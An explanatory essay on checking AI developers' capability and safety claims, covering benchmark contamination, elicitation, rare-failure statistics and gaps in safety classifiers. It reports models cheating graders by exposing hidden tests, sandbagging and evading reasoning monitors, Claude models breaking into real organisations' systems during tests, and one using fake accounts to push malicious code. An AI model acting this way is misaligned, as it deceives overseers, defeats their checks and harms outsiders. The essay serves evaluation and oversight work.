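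People also questioned OpenAI's involvement in the test. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI made the funding public only on the day OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI said that its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. No evidence emerged that it broke this promise, but outsiders couldn't check.

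Epoch AI then disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them, and began creating a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it held, its models should do noticeably worse on those 50.

Newer models have since replaced o3. Epoch AI now also runs a collection of open math problems. Nobody knew the solutions when Epoch AI chose the problems, so no developer could have trained on those solutions.

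### Cheating the grader

Many benchmarks use a program to mark the answers, and a model may satisfy the program without doing the task. METR (2026) found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In its trial submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed what the secret tests were checking for. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any public model it had tested using the same basic set of tools.

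METR couldn't settle on a single score because the result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. The score is 60% if cheating counts as success and 45% if it counts as failure, though the model might have solved some of those 15 tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving those tasks out gives 45 out of 85, or 53%. The best solution is to fix the weakness in the test and run those tasks again. Until then, a developer should publish all three numbers and the share of attempts that involved cheating.

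Finding the cheating takes work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation in which a model makes about a thousand attempts, six at each task. Other AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious transcripts, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged transcripts. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. A buyer can do a smaller version by reading 20 or 30 randomly chosen successful attempts. If a model cheated in 10% of its successes, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one example, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

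*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A fall in detected cheating could also mean that models have become better at hiding it. Testers can tell the difference by planting a known weakness in some tasks and recording every time a model uses it.

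### How much of the Mythos claim held up

Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview represented a "leap" in hacking skill drew accusations of exaggeration. Some people who had spread the warning also had doubts, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who put the odds that the model's capabilities had been overstated at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) split the claim into two parts, that Mythos was much better at finding software flaws and that it was much better at exploiting them (turning them into working attacks).

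The evidence on exploiting flaws mostly supported Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called just as good, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had looked at results from an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

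The index has its own weaknesses. It mixes tests that allowed a model one try at each task with tests that counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 8, 12 or 16 tries. Extra tries can raise a score greatly, as in the earlier bug-fixing example. Some of the results also came from Anthropic, including a perfect score on a set of smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. Thieves had attacked all of those contracts between 2020 and 2025, so the model may have read about some of the attacks during training.

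Anthropic didn't control all of the evidence, though. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could secure their software. In April, 21 major organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, a 3.6-fold increase in spending would explain the May figure without any improvement in the model.

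The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw, and their lead developer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. The security company AISLE reported that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but so were earlier models. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered, which both save people time.

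A direct test would run Mythos and an older model on the same code with the same budget, then count the real flaws each one found. Epoch AI knew of no public flaw-finding benchmark that was still hard enough for this comparison.

### Eight times as much code

Readers can also overstate a developer's claim. Anthropic reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code per day to its shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That doesn't make their research eight times as fast, because research also involves choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting the results.

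METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated what the figure implies, though some colleagues disagreed. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's output is *C*ᵃ*N*¹⁻ᵃ, where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work and *a* is the share of time originally spent on coding. If *a* is one half and *N* stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

Overall progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula that raises the researcher's speed-up to the power of 0.55, so a 2.8-fold speed-up for the researcher becomes a 1.8-fold speed-up in overall progress. The table applies the same formulas to more cautious assumptions about the code.

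| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Researcher's output | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the new code is as useful as the old | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| In addition, half the new code is barely worth having | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

The 1.83 comes from ten programmers in a METR trial in early 2025, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. Newer models may also write differently. But the calculation assumes that AI helped only with coding, which would make the estimates too low.

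Kwa thought coding tools had probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Anthropic could narrow the estimate by sampling its old and new code and measuring how much of each it could delete without changing what the programs do.

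### When the tests become too easy

A test can expose an exaggerated claim only if models without the claimed ability tend to fail it. In the earlier example, 90% of models with a capability passed a test and 20% of those without it did, so a pass raised the probability that a claim was true from 46% to 79%. If models improve until all of those with the capability pass and 90% of those without it also pass, a pass raises the probability only to 49%. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

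METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has become imprecise for the best models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By then the best models could do nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had claimed any figure in that range, the test could not have disproved it.

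Small decisions about the analysis also start to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When a test is too easy, the evaluator has to rely more on the developer. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence Anthropic shared.

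METR published a harder set of tests in November 2026. The title of its report begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and some require judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of those evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

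Tasks like these still separate strong claims from exaggerated ones, but people have to mark them, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. Their results can also differ greatly from those of the automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

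*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap when it compares task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark figures are extrapolations and some of the tasks that employees give a model may be impossible. A customer who wants to know how a model will do in their own office should give more weight to a trial there than to either the benchmark estimates or the companies' figures.

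## Finding understated capability

Breaking into a practice network shows that a model has the ability, but a failure is less conclusive because the model may only have needed a better prompt, more time or another try. If a model fails in all 20 of its attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and even that result applies only to the prompts and tools the tester used.

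Criminal markets offer little guidance on finding understated capability, because their sellers seldom hide what they can do. Escrow releases the money when the seller delivers what was promised, so nobody has a reason to look for further abilities. Customers also don't complain when a product is better than described.

Games are a closer parallel, and golfers and poker players talked about "sandbagging" before AI researchers did. A golfer who plays badly on purpose in casual rounds gets a higher handicap, which gives them a head start in competitions. Golf's rules now automatically lower a player's handicap after a single round far better than expected, because a good round is much harder to fake than a bad one.

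A claim may understate a dangerous ability because the developer worded its evidence too cautiously, the tester failed to draw out everything the model could do, or the model performed below its ability.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects as much improvement in its models in one year as they would otherwise make in two. AI use in research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

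In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering models up to 15 July. It said AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which made this claim with less certainty. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator, a measure that moves before benchmark scores do, implied a factor of 1.97.

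The public wording matched the estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it did not show how close the estimate was to 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2 and was unbiased, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 was about 44%. If it had the same standard error but was 0.15 too high, the chance was still about 18%. Few people who read "not yet" would have guessed either number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

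METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR was therefore objecting that Anthropic had left out this uncertainty, and did not accuse it of knowingly hiding that the models had crossed the threshold.

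Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, partly in the prospectus it was preparing for investors.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| August | AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress |
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It might "imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past recognised an acceleration only afterwards |
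| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The November decision doesn't prove that the August wording was wrong. Anthropic said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. But the policy had taken expectations into account since July, so readers in August needed Anthropic's forecast as well as its estimate of the current pace. They still can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts METR saw.

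Anthropic's policy ties the threshold to expensive measures, such as logging all critical AI development and carrying out ambitious security research, which gives the company a reason to stay below it. A prospectus creates the opposite pressure, because investors can sue if a company leaves out a serious risk. That may be why the plainest statement appeared in the prospectus, although Anthropic had also gathered more evidence since August.

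When a developer says a model is "below the threshold", a checker should ask for the central estimate, the range around it, and the developer's own probability that the true figure is above the threshold. The checker should also save the threshold's definition, since the developer may change it later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among its changes. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

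### What better elicitation could add

Weak elicitation can unintentionally produce a low score. A model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations unaided, and extra computing time lets it reason for longer, or make several attempts and choose the best. In July 2025, xAI published scores for its model Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts in many fields. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with code and web search. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, scored 44.4% with the same tools.

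A tester who gave Grok 4 no tools would have reported little more than half of the best score. Some of the gain from tools may have come from finding answers online, so the tester also needs to read the transcripts.

Outsiders usually have smaller budgets than developers. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher's offhand estimate that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as outsiders can. Even if the true ratio is 100, outsiders can learn little from a low-budget test about what the company's own staff can get from the same model.

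Testing at several budgets shows whether a score is still rising. The numbers below are invented.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 30% |
| $10 | 42% | 46% |
| $100 | 54% | 49% |

Suppose the danger threshold is 60%. Both models score below it at every budget tested, but model A gains 12 points each time the budget grows tenfold. If this trend continued, it would score 66% at $1,000 per task. Model B's gains have shrunk from 16 points to 3, so its highest score is a better guide to its limit.

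Further training, or fine-tuning, can raise a score either by showing the model what a good answer looks like or by teaching it something new. A single worked example is unlikely to teach much virology, so a large jump after one example suggests that the model already had the knowledge. A jump after 10,000 examples is harder to interpret. The distinction matters less if anyone can download the model, because attackers can train it too.

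Once testing stops, the highest score is a minimum for what the model can do. To set an upper limit, the tester has to add a margin. Suppose a model gets 48% on 200 virology questions, where sampling error is about 7 points either way, and better methods discovered after past tests raised scores by up to 10 points. The upper limit is then 65%, so the tester can't rule out an ability with a threshold of 60%. To rule it out, the model would have to score 43% or less. Adding both margins in full is deliberately cautious, since both errors would have to be large at once.

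The margin for future methods is a judgement, and a developer that wants to release a model will be tempted to keep it small. The developer should therefore publish the margin before the test, along with the past results that support it.

If a test is too easy, there may be no upper limit to report. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Such a result could show that a model had passed an 8-hour threshold, but not that it was below a 40-hour one.

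### Models that perform below their ability

Better prompts and larger budgets may not reveal what a model can do if it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, or a model might do it to avoid the consequences of a high score. Hidden underperformance can also be accidental. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge can leave it intact but hidden.

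In an early experiment in 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing normally on harmless ones. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues studied password-locked models, which researchers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. The password lets researchers verify that the ability is still there. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password, and sometimes other locked abilities too.

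Those experiments showed that sandbagging was possible and that training could often undo it, but not whether an evaluator could tell sandbagging models from honest ones. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with a game. A red team of three or four people prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Two were password-locked and had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password. The other three performed normally but behaved oddly in other ways, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team of the same size had to work out which versions were password-locked.

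The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagged all three honest ones. It therefore classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas labelling all five honest would have got three right.

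The blue team then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. It identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, so it must have misclassified at least two of the three honest ones.

Transcripts and prompts failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model's answers. The probes did better, but the honest models' odd habits triggered them. Training was the most effective method. Training on one correct demonstration from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Demonstrations from other tests did not help, though they had in the 2024 experiments. Training the models not to refuse did not help either. But the same demonstration that restored the sandbagging models sometimes raised an honest model's score, so training also led to false accusations.

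A false accusation matters less if the evaluator only wants to know what the model can do. If one demonstration raises a model's score from 45% to 70%, the evaluator should use 70% in deciding whether the model is dangerous, whatever caused the lower score. Evaluators need to know the cause only if they want to blame the developer or find out whether the model is hiding other abilities. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from the test before measuring dangerous abilities, without waiting for a reliable detector.

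Their result may overstate how well training works against sandbagging. Password-locked models could be easier to restore to full capability than models that sandbag for their own reasons, which might also resist the training. The researchers studied only ten models, including those from an easier practice game, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original. The tests also had clear right answers, and demonstrations may be harder to provide for open-ended tasks, especially those no human has done.

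### Newer ways to detect sandbagging

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried a method that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score near chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know the answers well enough to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and the probability of getting 12 or fewer is about one in a thousand.

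The method didn't carry over well. When Cacioli told small models to underperform, they favoured certain positions in the list of answers instead of avoiding the correct ones. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines whether this preference could be a warning sign, but cautions against relying on it alone. Neither signal would catch a model that gave a plausible number of right answers in a natural-looking pattern.

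Evaluators can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading, which increased METR's confidence. In a 2025 experiment, Li, Phuong and Siegel told models to sandbag and warned them that a monitor was reading their reasoning. When the models did sandbag, the monitor missed it 16% to 36% of the time. Reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence than reasoning that admits to it.

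*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below an ability that the evaluator may not know. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing a model with itself. They instructed models to hide dangerous abilities, then asked data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that a high score would lead to the ability's removal. A large drop in accuracy when the note is present suggests that the model can answer but is holding back. This method wouldn't work on a model that also treats the version without the note as a test, a problem that affects safety testing too.

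Published detection rates can be overstated. As *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) explains, researchers usually build one sandbagging model and report how well their detector separates it from an honest one. The paper instead tests detectors on models trained to defeat them. This is a fairer test for a checker who suspects the developer, since a developer that wanted a low score could train its model the same way. Results from probes also vary from model to model and carry over poorly to other kinds of deception, according to a research summary in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

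If sandbagging is rare, many of the models that even a good detector flags may be honest. Suppose one model in 20 sandbags, and a detector catches 90% of the sandbagging models but also flags 20% of the honest ones. Only about 19% of the flagged models are sandbagging. If the detector flagged only 2% of honest models, about 70% of the flagged models would be sandbagging. The evaluator should respond to a flag with more elicitation before accusing anyone.

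### Evidence from outside the test

Ordinary use of a model can reveal abilities that tests missed. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field since its release. METR's own tests also supported the conclusion.

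If nobody reports that a model has automated research, that is evidence that it can't, because many people would try and would be proud to succeed. A lack of reports is almost no evidence that a model can't help someone build a weapon, since anyone it had helped would keep quiet.

Trends across models can also show that a score is suspiciously low. If a developer's new model is on trend in mathematics, coding and chemistry but well below it in virology, a checker should ask why. There may be a good explanation. For example, the developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, in which case it should be able to show what it removed.

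A trend built only from released models can understate how fast capabilities are improving. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated acceleration in the company's combined benchmark index from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one of the internal models, which Anthropic calls Model 2, appears to be more powerful than the released Mythos models, and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release it.

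On the combined index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. The gap was larger when Anthropic tested whether its models could find the underlying cause of research problems that its staff had already solved. The scores below come from Mowshowitz's commentary.

| Model | Problems diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
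| Anthropic's mark for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

Mowshowitz guesses that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal research instead of general use. A combined score can hide a strong specialised skill, so a checker should look at the separate results for the ability being checked.

The research problems also excluded those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so Model 2's score of 62.8% may understate the share of Anthropic's research problems that the model can handle. If Anthropic removed 40 of every 100 problems and Model 2 could solve all 40, it could diagnose about 78 of the original 100, not 63. The score can still be compared with the 85% mark, provided that Anthropic set the mark for the harder selection.

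A developer's own use of a model is another clue, because staff won't keep relying on something that doesn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its shared programs. If a developer called its model a mediocre programmer while relying on it that much, its behaviour would contradict its claim. But a share of code doesn't show which parts were difficult. Evaluators can learn more by asking which tasks staff have stopped doing by hand, and which they tried to hand over but took back.

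Surveys can supply some of those answers if the developer runs them well. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models for having too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and framing that could affect the replies. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as a "no", which made the model look less capable. A small survey leaves a lot of room for error. If 15 employees all say that a model can't replace them, it might still be able to replace as many as 18% of all employees.

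Staff can also overestimate how much AI helps them, as they may have done in the informal polls where they put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, checks that figure by working backwards from METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled:

1. Models improve through better training methods and through more computing power. If methods had supplied two-thirds of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
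2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power isn't growing any faster, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

This is close to what the staff said. But the simpler formula that Kwa used for Anthropic's code implies that researchers need to be only about 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress, and that a 12-fold speed-up would nearly quadruple it. The polls support METR's estimate if Cotra's assumptions are right, but if Kwa's are right, either the staff were exaggerating or METR's estimate was too low. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, which might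 help settle the question.

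## Checking claims that a system is safe

A customer can check that a model fixes bugs by giving it some bugs to fix. Checking that a model won't help anyone make a nerve agent is much harder, because the claim is that something won't happen. Failures may be too rare to show up in ordinary use, and when one does occur, it may hurt someone who had no part in the sale.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5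 used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer to approve malicious code.

A satisfied customer is no evidence that a system is safe for everyone else. Most of the protections that work between buyers and sellers fail when the harm falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality. If a model finishes a customer's job but breaks into a stranger's server along the way, the customer has no reason to hold back an escrow payment or leave a bad review, and the stranger may not notice. Anthropic discovered the first three break-ins only by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and then told the organisations affected.

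### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 100,000 failures.

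| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row, but the tests can't prove it. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a 300-run test would have about a 0.6% chance of including one.

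The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a search finds only half of them, 300 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. The company found them in August 2026 while gathering files to share with METR, and they contained the fourth break-in.

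Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but less so than 481 million independent trials would be, because trials count towards the limit only if they resemble the situations in which a failure could happen. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a model working on a properly sealed computer could not have broken into anything.

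### When an attacker chooses the question

An attacker searches for phrasings that make a safeguard fail instead of asking questions at random. Suppose that one phrasing in 100,000 gets a dangerous request past a filter. A tester who tries 300 random phrasings has a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 phrasings has a 63% chance, and can then reuse the successful phrasing or post it online. The failures are no longer independent, because the first success makes thousands of others possible. Dividing three by the number of clean trials therefore doesn't give a useful estimate of the risk from this attacker.

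The amount of work it takes to get past a safeguard is a better measure of safety than the share of harmful prompts it blocks. If a developer reports that a filter blocked 99.9% of harmful prompts, that figure covers only one list of prompts, and the developer may have adjusted the filter to that list. It is more informative to report that ten skilled people spent 500 hours each, with full documentation, and found no method that worked on most of the test questions. Another team could refute that claim by finding such a method.

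The result of testing a safeguard depends on who attacks it. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the UK AI Security Institute seems to have been much better at finding new ways past Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other sources were. If Anthropic had relied only on those other sources, the same safeguards would have looked stronger. A checker should ask who the testers were, what they knew about the safeguard and whether they had broken similar ones before.

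### Eleven months without the filters

A safeguard can't stop an attacker if it isn't running. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, programs that read a conversation and block help with biological weapons. In its August 2026 risk report, the company disclosed that until April 2026 these classifiers had not covered the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models.

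About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating prepared answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations, so staff had no alerts to review.

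Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer, a person paid to try to make a model misbehave. In an earlier description of its safeguards, Anthropic said it manually vetted users who were exempt from the classifiers. That may have been accurate for the customers it had in mind, but the contractors were exempt too.

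To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

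Red-teaming was also the job that Anthropic thought an attacker could have taken. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Claude had flagged, finding no misuse in them would still allow for about 35 cases of misuse among the 378. A company of Anthropic's size could easily have read them all. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and that seems plausible. But its evidence is weakest for red-teamers, whose work would best disguise misuse.

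Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk as very low without considering the contractor platforms, and now rates the February risk as low. The Next Web reports that the company said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. It had already found one in April, when an outsider's tip led it to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks they could use Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers.

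More tests of the classifiers would not have revealed either problem. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests but covers only 95% of traffic. If dangerous requests were spread evenly across traffic, about 6% would get through, mostly by the uncovered routes. An attacker who knew about those routes could get every dangerous request through. A checker should ask for a list of every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors. The developer can then test each route by sending a harmless request designed to trigger the filter and confirming that the filter blocks and records it.

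### Taking a written safety argument apart

Anthropic's February rating depended on the unstated premise that the classifiers covered everyone who might misuse the model. Reviewers look for such gaps by listing an argument's premises, the evidence for each, and the results that would refute it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, examines another part of the February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. For each major claim, METR assessed the reasoning and how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, and said whether it agreed. The table summarises three of METR's objections. The refuting results are illustrations and don't come from METR.

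| Premise | METR's objection | A result that would refute the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to doing all the work of AI research | The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees | The model does a junior researcher's whole job for a month |
| AI research is a good early warning for other fields | Probably true, but it needed an explicit argument | A model automates virology research while still failing at AI research |
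| Without full automation, the risk is low | AI could do all the experiments while people chose the direction, and progress could still speed up greatly | Progress becomes several times faster with people still in charge |

Anthropic relied on the survey because most of its automatic tests had become too easy for its models. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimous.

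Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so the follow-up could only lower the result. Employees had also read in the survey that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and were asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

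METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of outside evidence, such as months of public use. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. That evidence won't be available for a model that a developer uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so the developer's own argument has to be much stronger.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing from it. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if none appeared. Anthropic could also have vetoed a later review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so it could test the report's reasoning but not the facts behind it.

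METR had examined an earlier argument more closely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe through harmful actions was very low but not negligible. To check this, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. METR also asked the company to make the answers available to its staff, and arranged to interview employees who hadn't yet seen them. An employee who unknowingly contradicted an answer would have exposed a mistake or a lie.

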